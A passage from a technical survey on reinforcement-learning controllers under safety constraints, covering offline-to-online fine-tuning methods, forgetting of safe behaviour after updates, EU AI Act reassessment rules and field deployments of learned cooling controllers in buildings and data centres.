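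Chen and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The first is wrong value estimates. Many algorithms that learn from logs deliberately raise the estimated cost of actions missing from the logs, because they can't try those actions. Most logged steps have no cost, so the policy starts online training with cost estimates near zero for everything in the logs and high for everything else. This gives it little incentive to try anything new.

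The reward estimates were poor too. Chen and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked actions, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. For situations from the logs, the correlation was −0.39 for reward and 0.17 for cost.

The other cause is the Lagrange multiplier. On BallCircle, one offline algorithm finished with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. In the delivery robot example, with a limit of 2 and a multiplier of 1,500, the robot would take route C, whose cost is 0. The update rule used earlier would then lower the multiplier by 0.5 per round, so the robot would need about 3,000 rounds before route B became as attractive as C. Starting the multiplier at zero avoids this delay but brings back the early violations of ordinary Lagrangian training.

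### Marvel's two remedies

Marvel corrects the value estimates before any online training. It holds the old policy π<sub>0</sub> fixed and re-estimates its reward and cost from the same logs, this time without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. Each reward estimate moves towards

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big].$$

The last term is a bonus that grows where the old policy is uncertain, which encourages exploration there. The cost estimates have a similar term, and Chen and colleagues' analysis supports making it smaller. They also prove that after *K* rounds the error is at most γ<sup>*K*</sup> of the original, plus an amount that comes mainly from the limited data. With γ = 0.99, 500 rounds would leave less than 1% of the original error. In their tests, both correlations rose to 0.83 for situations from the logs, but only to 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for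 cost in random situations.

The corrected policy is bolder, so its cost can jump when online training begins. Marvel therefore uses a PID multiplier whose gains change during training. For the proportional gain, the rule is

$$K_P\leftarrow K_P\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c}\Big),$$

where *c̄* is the recent average cost and α is a new constant that sets the speed of adjustment. The gain grows while the average is above the limit and shrinks while it is below, staying between a tenth and ten times its initial value.

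Both remedies were necessary. With corrected estimates but a standard multiplier, the cost took much longer to fall. The policy stagnated when only the adaptive multiplier was used. The plain warm start in the table already has the adaptive multiplier, so most of its problems there must come from the uncorrected estimates.

On BallCircle, Chen and colleagues got a final reward of 64 when they corrected only the cost estimates and 365 when they corrected only the reward estimates. Discarding the old estimates and learning new ones from the logs was far worse, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 51. So the old estimates were still a useful starting point, even though they had ranked actions so badly.

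The results on six tasks are more mixed than BallCircle suggests. Each cell gives the final reward, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | From scratch | Plain warm start | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 242 (10.9) | 177 (18.5) | 604 (19.8) |
| BallRun | 315 (5.6) | 132 (23.0) | 307 (5.5) |
| CarCircle | 115 (12.7) | 142 (24.1) | 341 (19.5) |
| CarRun | 294 (7.2) | 391 (16.9) | 548 (18.2) |
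| AntCircle | 1.5 (0.0) | 1.3 (0.0) | 5.6 (0.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,074 (28.8) | 974 (15.4) | 1,545 (20.0) |

On CarRun, the plain warm start clearly beat training from scratch, and on HalfCheetah it met the limit when training from scratch did not. Marvel met the limit on all six tasks and earned the most reward of the three methods on five of them. None of these tests changed the limit. The mismatch came from switching between offline and online training, and tightening the limit as well would add a second mismatch.

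### Fine-tuning on safe and unsafe examples

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can also work without cost estimates or a multiplier. The method starts with a policy that imitates high-reward logged episodes, regardless of their cost. It then fine-tunes this policy, without running the robot, on 100 logged episodes that met the cost limit and 20 that broke it. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which developers use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

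For a robot, a pair consists of two actions in the same state, *a*<sup>+</sup> (preferred) and *a*<sup>−</sup> (rejected). Logs seldom contain both, so the algorithm takes one from the logs and draws the other from the current policy. In a safe episode the logged action is the preferred one, and in an unsafe episode it is the rejected one. The algorithm then compares the new policy π<sub>θ</sub> with the old policy π<sub>ref</sub>:

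$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes the delivery robot's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. If B is the preferred route and A the rejected one, Δ is ln 2 − ln 0.89, or about 0.81. Training minimises

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+w\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],$$

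where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a larger Δ lowers the loss. The constant β scales Δ. The term with the weight *w* is the imitation term, which keeps the logged safe actions likely.

Verma and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated tasks. The table shows normalised rewards and gives costs as multiples of the limit, so a cost of 1 or less is acceptable.

| Task | Cost before | Cost after | Reward before | Reward after |
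|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 8.04 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CarGoal | 3.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 8.01 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| HopperVelocity | 8.24 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PointGoal | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 6.34 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 9.81 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| BallCircle | 3.73 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BallRun | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
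| CarRun | 1.89 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| CarCircle | 4.58 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| DroneRun | 6.77 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Verma and colleagues report that violations and serious failures fell by 60% to 92%. The average costs in the table fell by more, by 73% to over 99%, and 11 of the 12 tasks ended within the limit. Their claim that the reward is expert-level is harder to accept, because the policies kept only about three-quarters of their reward on average and less than half on BallRun.

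A policy that simply imitated the 100 safe episodes met the limit on only six tasks, so comparing safe actions with unsafe ones helps. The imitation term is also essential, because without it the return collapsed within 10,000 training steps, although the cost fell even further. One likely reason is that Δ measures only relative changes. If the robot's probabilities became 0.45, 0.08 and 0.47, Δ would be about 0.58, which counts as an improvement even though the preferred route B had become less likely. Most of the lost probability would have gone to C, which is not part of the comparison.

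The method is meant for people who find it easier to rank trips than to score them, but these tests used recorded costs to determine which episodes were safe. On the Walker task, fine-tuning took about 1.5 hours, while two methods that learn a policy from the logs took more than 10.

### Adding constraints to a mobile network

In *Temporally Consistent Graph Q-Networks for Intelligent Network Control* (2026), Veiksaar and Bouton, working at Ericsson, fine-tuned a controller for a new constraint. They simulated a mobile network with 21 sectors, each using four frequency bands. Once an hour, the controller decided for each sector whether to switch off one band to save energy. Its original reward penalised switching it off if the average speed on a second band was then 50 megabits per second or less. The researchers added similar penalties for the other two bands, with thresholds of 15 and 100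 megabits per second.

The researchers gave each controller 2,500 further steps, a tenth of the original training. Controllers that started from the old weights adapted much faster than one that started from random weights, and outperformed it from the beginning. This held whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole neural network or froze the part that encodes the state of the mobile network. At one decision an hour, 2,500 steps would take 104 days on a live mobile network. Li, Madhukumar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Operation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Real-World Network Management*, recommend training in a simulator first, so that fine-tuning needs few real interactions.

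Neither success involved the problems that held back Chen and colleagues' warm start. PREFINE changes the action probabilities directly, so it has no cost estimates or multiplier to carry over. The Ericsson controller kept its value estimates, but it had learned them by acting, without an artificial penalty on unfamiliar actions. Its new constraints were fixed penalties in the reward, so it had no multiplier either.

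The Ericsson controller also benefited from an encoder that had learned to predict speeds on three bands, including the two newly constrained ones. Its head start might have been much smaller if the new rule had covered something the encoder had never learned to predict, such as dropped calls.

### One agent through ten months of changes

The longest well-documented case of reusing a policy is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained one agent for ten months while the game, the agent's inputs and its network kept changing (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). At each of more than twenty major changes, they transferred the old weights to the new version, which they called surgery. Where possible, they arranged the weights so that the new network initially behaved exactly like the old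 one.

OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final version of the code and the game. Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 770 for the original OpenAI Five. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations per second. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

Rerun, trained from scratch, was a better agent and took a fifth of the computing, but it benefited from what the team had learned during those ten months, including which settings worked. Retraining for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery was the sensible choice while the requirements kept changing, and retraining became attractive once they had settled. Dota 2 had no safety constraints, so the comparison doesn't show how repeated updates would affect an agent's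 compliance with them.

### How an update destroys old safety

A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so training it on a new task can also change the agent's actions in states the agent never visits during that training. Engineers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting, and the agent can lose safe behaviour in the same way.

*SafeAdapt* measures this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent first learned one lake and then trained on another with holes in different places. The table shows its results back on the first lake after this second round of training, averaged over ten training runs. A critical state is one where at least one move could lead into a hole.

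| Update method | Safe in critical states, old lake | Safe trips, old lake | Reached goal, old lake | Reached goal, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the agent chose a safe move in 88% of the critical states on the old lake, but only 10% of its trips there were safe. A wrong move in a single state can make most trips unsafe if the agent's usual route passes through that state. The agent forgot safe moves even though its network received an input that identified the lake.

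Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a common defence. It estimates how strongly each weight affected the old behaviour and adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> is a weight, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces forgetting but can't rule it out, because a large enough reward on the new task outweighs it.

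### Updates with a certificate

SafeAdapt replaces the penalty with a fixed boundary. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers label every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step.
2. The algorithm finds a range for each weight, centred on its old value, such that every combination of weights within the ranges chooses safe actions in all critical states.
3. During fine-tuning, the algorithm moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge.

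The proof for the second step uses the fact that if *M* actions are safe in some state and the policy gives them a total probability above *M*/(*M* + 1), the most likely action is safe. This is because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(*M* + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. If three of four moves are safe, for example, the test requires their total probability to be more than 75%. The algorithm calculates a lower bound on this total over the whole range of weights, and widens the ranges as far as the bound allows.

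The guarantee covers every update, including those in the middle of training, and it needs no filter at run time. But it applies only to systems with a finite number of states and actions, and only if the controller always takes its most likely action. Engineers must also be able to label every unsafe action. Each label covers only the next step, so for a machine that needs time to brake, the labels would have to come from a safe set like the ones that filters use.

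The ranges may also exclude every policy that does the new task well. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than unrestricted fine-tuning. The calculated bounds become looser as networks grow.

The certificate covers only the old constraint, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy meets a new one. It is useful if the old conditions may return, for example if a delivery robot works in two cities with different closed streets.

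### Learning through repeated changes

A controller for a system that changes repeatedly has to satisfy the current constraint and still work when old conditions return. Coursey and colleagues tested this with their running robot, which lost or regained a leg every million steps while the speed limit stayed the same. In the table, "forgetting" is the drop in reward when the robot returned to an earlier condition, as a share of what it had previously gained there.

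| Method | Final reward | Total cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 | 7,368 | 24% |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 24% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 831 | 28% |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 59% |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 18% |

EWC alone did not improve safety, and CPO kept the cost low but showed the most forgetting. Safe EWC, one of Coursey and colleagues' own methods, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and then applies EWC. It had the lowest average cost, but its cost varied so much over five runs that its advantage over CPO is uncertain. Coursey and colleagues also tried giving less protection to weights that had led to high-cost behaviour, without penalising cost in the reward. That version had a total cost of 6,294, nearly as high as plain EWC.

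Safe EWC failed on a harder benchmark, in which a robot arm had to push objects without tipping over a coffee mug. It completed 14% of its tasks, compared with 89% for unconstrained PPO and 12% and 1% for the two Lagrangian methods. CPO completed 85%, but its safety cost was nearly three times Safe EWC's. No method was both safe and useful on this benchmark. The forgetting scores measure lost performance rather than lost safety, so they don't show how well the robots retained their constraints.

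### Protecting recorded successes

Another way to prevent forgetting is to leave the old policy frozen and add small corrections that activate only in certain situations. Even then, a correction can activate at the wrong time and spoil something the old policy did well. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, prevent this for a set of recorded successes. Their simulated humanoid robots have to recover from pushes. Each update has four steps:

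1. Push the robot in different ways until the controller fails.
2. Search for a correction that lets it recover.
3. Fit a rule for when to apply the correction. The rule must not activate in any state from the recorded successes.
4. Replay all the protected successes, and reject the update unless every one is exactly the same as before.

The guarantee holds because a correction that never activates in a recorded state leaves the controller's first action unchanged. In a simulator without randomness, the controller then reaches the same next state, takes the same second action, and so on to the end.

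Li and colleagues made two updates for each of four motions and tested the controllers on 192 pushes not used for training. The original controllers recovered from 60 of these pushes and the updated ones from 122, including all of the original 60.

The protection also blocked some recoveries. When Li and colleagues removed it and refitted the activation rules, the same corrections handled 33 more of the test pushes but lost 11 that the protected version handled. Eight of the recorded successes also became failures. The tradeoff differed between motions. For one, protection blocked 13 recoveries and prevented no losses on the test pushes, while for another it blocked nine recoveries and prevented six losses.

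Repeated updates were not reliable either. In two further runs on one of the robots, the first update succeeded and the second never started. The procedure only works on pushes that both the original and updated controllers fail to handle, so it can't repair a case that an earlier update broke. On a physical robot, noise would also prevent exact replays. An operator adding a new constraint would first have to delete any recorded success that violates it, since the method would otherwise preserve the violation.

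Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, instead propose keeping a record of every failure found, because fixing one can bring back another. Their algorithm searches for starting states from which the policy ends in a violation and trains a second network, the safety critic, to recognise them. It then adjusts the policy until the critic predicts no violation, and searches again.

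If the search can prove that no failures remain, the repaired policy is safe from every starting state. However, the loop may never end, and a search that only samples situations gives no such proof. Boetius and Leue report no experiments, so it is unclear how well this works.

### Reassessment after a change

An operator who changes a controller may also have to get it reassessed. Under the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must ensure that it passes a conformity assessment. This checks the system against requirements such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that only reduces a building's heating bill would probably not count.

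Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the same operator continues to use the system. Under Article 25, an operator who makes the modification also takes on the legal duties of a provider.

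Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This could cover a plant controller that retrains every day, if the documentation describes the retraining and its effects on performance.

The same distinction applies to the other ways of handling a new constraint. If a provider had its conditioned policy assessed for cost limits from 10 to 70, a change from 40 to 20 would be foreseen. Fine-tuning the policy for a rule nobody anticipated would be an unforeseen change. Adding a safety filter could also meet the definition, even if the policy's weights are frozen, because the definition concerns changes to the system, which includes the filter.

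Methods that limit an update could help a provider show that compliance is unaffected. SafeAdapt's certificate identifies which old behaviour an update can't alter, and Li and colleagues' replays show which recorded runs stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't identify what is unchanged, so engineers would have to repeat all their tests. The Act doesn't name either method as sufficient evidence.

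The definition in Article 3(23) has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reassessment duty would start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need third-party safety checks under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duty already binds a particular operator depends on the amended timetable in the current consolidated text.

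Under Article 111, most high-risk systems in use before the start date come under these requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator could therefore run an old controller for years without an assessment, and then need one because of a major redesign to meet a new constraint.

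## A deployed example: cooling commercial buildings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the constraints themselves and tested the controller in simulation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller trained by reinforcement learning that had to follow the rules of two working facilities. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, used it to run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Engineers could change many of its limits without retraining anything, but working out what the limits should be took a lot of time.

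### Predicting energy use and sensor readings

Each plant supplies cold water for air conditioning. Chillers cool the water, pumps move it, and outdoor cooling towers release the heat. Before BCOOLER, hand-written rules controlled each plant. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose new values for 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps in use.

BCOOLER uses networks to predict the consequences of an action, and it searches for the action with the best predictions. None of its networks outputs actions. The networks take 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings as inputs. One output predicts the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 predicts the highest or lowest value of a sensor reading over the same period, for comparison with a limit.

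Ten networks with different starting weights each make a prediction. The average of these predictions, μ, is the estimate, and their standard deviation, σ, measures its uncertainty. The engineers retrained the networks every day, partly because the plants kept changing. For example, chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it after cleaning, and temperature sensors drift.

### Choosing among 100,000 actions

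At each step, BCOOLER does the following:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every limit on the settings themselves.
2. It predicts the power use and the 24 constrained readings for each combination.
3. It discards combinations that might break a limit on a reading. For an upper limit *u*, it keeps only those with μ + σ ≤ *u*.
4. It usually takes the remaining combination with the lowest cautious estimate of power use, μ + σ.

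On 5% of steps, or about 14 a day, it instead picks at random from the remaining combinations, favouring those with low predicted power use and high uncertainty. This gives the networks more varied data, at some risk to the plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a simulator because a policy learned online might let equipment overheat. The BCOOLER team had no accurate simulator of their plants.

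Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F, and three combinations remain after the first step.

| Combination | Predicted highest temperature, μ | Uncertainty, σ | μ + σ | Cautious estimate of power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 °F | 0.5 | 45.3 °F | 400 kW |
| 2 | 44.3 °F | 0.4 | 44.7 °F | 420 kW |
| 3 | 43.2 °F | 0.3 | 43.5 °F | 450 kW |

BCOOLER rejects combination 1 and chooses combination 2. If the manager lowers the limit to 44 °F, BCOOLER chooses combination 3, using the same networks and predictions.

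This check is weaker than a filter with a safe set, because it covers only the next 15 minutes and depends on learned predictions. Control returns to the old rules if the check rejects every combination, if BCOOLER exceeds a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if staff switch BCOOLER off. The building's own management system also checks each action and can change it.

### Which changes need retraining

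Engineers store the limits as a list of inequalities in a configuration file, separate from the networks. How much work a new constraint requires therefore depends on what it limits.

| New constraint | Work required |
|---|---|
| Limit on a setting, such as a chiller's target temperature | Edit the configuration |
| Different value for an existing limit on a reading | Edit the configuration |
| Limit on a reading that the networks don't predict | Add an output and retrain |
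| Lower limit on a reading that had only an upper one | Add an output and retrain |
| Rule that covers hours or weeks | Write or change rules by hand |

A lower limit needs its own output because the existing output predicts only the highest value. Engineers can take the training targets for any new output from old logs if the plant already recorded the reading it predicts.

Rules that cover longer periods don't fit the 15-minute predictions. For example, chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote separate rules to choose the number of chillers and let BCOOLER choose the other settings. The chillers' running time also had to be balanced over several weeks, so the team didn't let BCOOLER decide the order in which chillers ran.

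Editing the configuration is safe only where the predictions are accurate. Loosening a limit can allow settings that the plant has never used. The ten networks' predictions should differ more for those settings, which makes BCOOLER less likely to choose them, but the predictions could be similar and still wrong. The predictions also assume that later decisions will resemble those in the logs, and a new limit changes the later decisions. BCOOLER makes only three decisions in 15 minutes, so the resulting error is probably small.

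Penalizing each violation is the more usual design, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much those values affect energy use. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and tried 12 penalty weights, from 0.02 to 2, for temperatures outside the comfort range. At the largest weight, two learned controllers and one that planned with a model differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing the weighted penalty with a constraint changed energy use by 7% to 33%. A manager can state a temperature limit but is unlikely to know whether the right weight is 0.05 or 0.4, and energy use changed most between those two values.

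### Three months of alternating days

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for about three months at each site. BCOOLER and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial complex.

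This was a careful comparison by the standards of the field. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling controllers in real buildings. They judged that 71% of the field demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In the rest, the average cost saving in commercial buildings was 13%, so BCOOLER's energy savings were not unusual. But BCOOLER's team had tuned the old rules before the test, so the savings might have been larger compared with an ordinary plant.

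Most of the opportunity to save energy came in cooler weather and at lower loads, when the equipment had spare capacity. BCOOLER often made the cooling towers work harder to produce colder water, which saved more energy in the chillers than the extra work in the towers used.

Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER saved energy while satisfying the constraints, but in their detailed results it satisfied the limits on readings only most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some violations occurred because a limit was too tight for either controller to meet. An operator who needs a hard constraint on a reading couldn't rely on this result.

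### Writing the constraints down

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. The team compiled them from earlier projects and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but they couldn't list every rule in advance, having never needed to state them so precisely.

Some rules were also complicated. One of them, rewritten with simpler symbols, kept a temperature at or below

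$$\min\big(C,\;3+\max(B,\;\min(A,\,x))\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad x=A-(A-B)\,\frac{T-T_A}{T_B-T_A}.$$

Some of the capital letters stand for sensor readings, and the others stand for values that managers chose and could change. Suppose *T* is the outdoor temperature, and the managers chose *A* = 50, *B* = 42, *T*<sub>A</sub> = 60, *T*<sub>B</sub> = 80 and *C* = 52. The limit is then 52 °F when it is 60 °F outside, 49 °F at 70 °F and 45 °F at 80 °F. If a manager raised *B* to 51, which is above *A*, the limit would be 52 °F in all weather, and the formula has no check that would flag this.

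Reasonable rules can also conflict. Suppose one requires a flow of at least 3,000 gallons a minute, another allows each pump at most 1,400, and a third allows only two pumps at night. No settings satisfy all three at night. The team discovered such conflicts when BCOOLER generated no permitted action on some steps. They identified the constraints responsible and worked with Trane to fix them.

Other constraints left some actions available but ruled out good ones. The engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those constraints.

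Both checks find constraints that are too strict. A missing constraint is harder to notice, because breaking an unwritten rule can look like a clever way to save energy. The comparison also assumes that the old controller's behaviour is still acceptable. If an operator introduces a limit to end an old practice, the old controller's violations are no reason to relax that limit. The operator would also have to update the old rules before using them as a fallback.

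Limiting a setting can also have a different effect from limiting a sensor reading. At one point, the main sensor had to show supply water at 45 °F or below, but one chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so setting that chiller to 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set it to 47 °F, which met the limit without cooling the water more than necessary. A 45 °F cap on the setting would have ruled out that choice.

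Luo and colleagues call this work time-consuming but don't say how many hours it took. Only 13 of the papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss related difficulties. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues compare a learned controller with a planning controller, each run for a month in an occupied house. They estimate that installing the learned controller in another house would take about a third less engineering effort, though starting it safely was difficult.

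### Testing a model before deployment

The data from the old rules covered less than a year, and many settings never changed in that time. Networks trained on this data could predict energy use well from the other readings without using the settings, so a low prediction error didn't show that a network was useful for choosing settings.

The team instead tested whether the predictions changed correctly when a single setting changed. At a cooling load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kW), for example, the records showed that two chillers used more energy than one. At 800 tons, two used less. A good network should predict both effects. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and old data, generated many tests from them, and combined the results into one score:

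$$\text{score}=\text{average of }\frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size of that change}} .$$

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Suppose turning off a chiller should save 50 kW and the typical change is also 50 kW. If the network predicts no saving, that test contributes an error of 1.

The tests led to two fixes. Engineers gave each group of outputs only the inputs relevant to it, which improved the score even when it raised the ordinary prediction error. They also stopped training on data from the old rules, even though it was about ten times as plentiful as data from BCOOLER. The networks had failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, probably because the old rules always set the pumps in much the same way.

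An operator who adds a limit on a new reading could use the same kind of test, after working out how that reading should respond to each setting. The average might still hide one badly wrong prediction, so the new output would need its own pass mark. These tests check only the predictions, so they can't reveal a missing or badly written constraint.

### Comparisons the trial left out

Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They say they didn't have time, because each version would have had to run long enough to face a range of conditions. In a three-month test, three controllers taking turns would each have run for only about 30 days.

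The trial also didn't compare BCOOLER with a frozen copy of itself or with a policy fully retrained for each set of constraints, and the paper doesn't report energy use before and after individual constraint changes. The savings grew during the trial, but that could reflect better predictions, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The trial shows that engineers could change limits on a running system, but it doesn't show how much performance they lost by keeping the same predictors.

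A simulator would make such comparisons easier. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) built one from physical equations and checked it against data from a large cooling plant in the United States, as described in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. They also warn that a policy trained at one facility may not work at another, so success at two sites is limited evidence of success at a third. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accordingly lists BCOOLER as a field trial.

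### A data centre in 2024

Evidence from live systems still lags behind the development of new algorithms, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues describe one of the more substantial recent deployments. They trained a policy on old logs and used it to control the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms in China. The policy ran for over 2,000 hours during 2024 with no observed violations of the temperature limit.

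Their policy handles that limit differently from BCOOLER. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward includes a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\big(1+\exp(T-\rho)\big),$$

where *T* is the temperature and ρ is the limit. The expression is 0.05 when the air is 3 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 when it is 2 °C above. The policy therefore learns to keep some distance from the limit. But changing ρ changes the reward, so the operator would have to recalculate the rewards in the logs and train the policy again.

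| | BCOOLER | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit | Checked before each action | Penalty in the reward |
| Work to change its value | Edit the configuration | Retrain from logs |
| Comparison with the old controller | Alternating days | Separate periods with similar server loads |
| Energy counted | Whole chiller plant | Air-cooling units only |
| Saving | 9% and 13% | 14% to 21% |

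The savings in the last row aren't directly comparable. Zhan and colleagues' policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly more, which can shift some of the work to chillers that weren't included in the measurement. The 21% figure also comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours on one day in May. A six-day run in September saved 16% in both rooms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) similarly warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites.

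The data centre's operator introduced the policy in stages, first letting it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and then all of them. An operator could introduce a retrained policy the same way, and the units still under the old controller would limit the damage from a mistake.

Zhan and colleagues also ran the comparisons that BCOOLER lacked, on a separate test system with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They set the limit at 22 °C, stricter than the data centre's 25 °C, and ran each controller for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learned controllers saved energy but often exceeded the limit. Zhan and colleagues' controller never exceeded it, but saved less energy when trained without a physics-based rule. They did not change the limit after training a policy, so neither deployment measures what an operator gains by retraining when the limit changes.

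## When operators want different things

The BCOOLER team had to work out with facility managers what the limits should be. A controller that serves several operators needs this work for each of them. Operators of different sites may want different behaviour, as when one city tolerates more close passes than another. Several parties may share one controller, as shops and residents share the delivery robot on their street. One operator's wishes may also change, for example after a complaint.

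Operators have to compromise only if they share a controller. Different sites can each have their own policy, though this takes more resources. An operator whose wishes change needs only one policy at a time, but their earlier feedback may no longer reflect what they want. Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, separates experts who disagree across scenarios from a preference that shifts within one scenario, and handles both with a policy that takes the preference as an input.

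### Preferences and constraints

A preference is a trade-off, such as giving up one unit of reward to avoid one close pass. A constraint is a limit the controller must meet no matter how much reward it loses. Engineers can often write the same requirement either way. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three versions of a requirement for a heating and cooling system. One treats it as a preference, using a fixed penalty that gives violations a weight of 0.6 and two other terms 0.2 each. The other two treat it as a constraint, one by using a Lagrange multiplier on the average violation and the other by projecting each action.

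A penalty weight that works at one site can fail to meet the same limit at another. Suppose two cities both set an average limit of 2 close passes. In the first, a weight of 1 makes routes A and B equally good, and the right mix of them meets the limit. In the second, route B runs past a school and averages 2.5 close passes instead of 1. With a weight of 1, routes A, B and C are then worth 6, 4.5 and 4, so the robot always takes A and makes 4 close passes. The right weight there is 1.5. A very large weight would keep the robot within the limit in both cities, but it would always take C and earn only 4.

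The shape of the penalty matters too. According to *CSPO*, a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constraint exactly only as its weight grows without bound. With the original routes and a limit of 0.5, each extra unit of cost earns the robot 3 more reward. If the penalty is ρ times the squared excess, the best policy has a cost of 0.5 + 3/(2ρ), which is above the limit for any finite ρ. The cost is 0.65 when ρ is 10 and 0.515 when ρ is 100. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) similarly warns that fixed penalties for overspending on bridge maintenance don't guarantee that a plan stays within its budget.

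### Two limits and one policy

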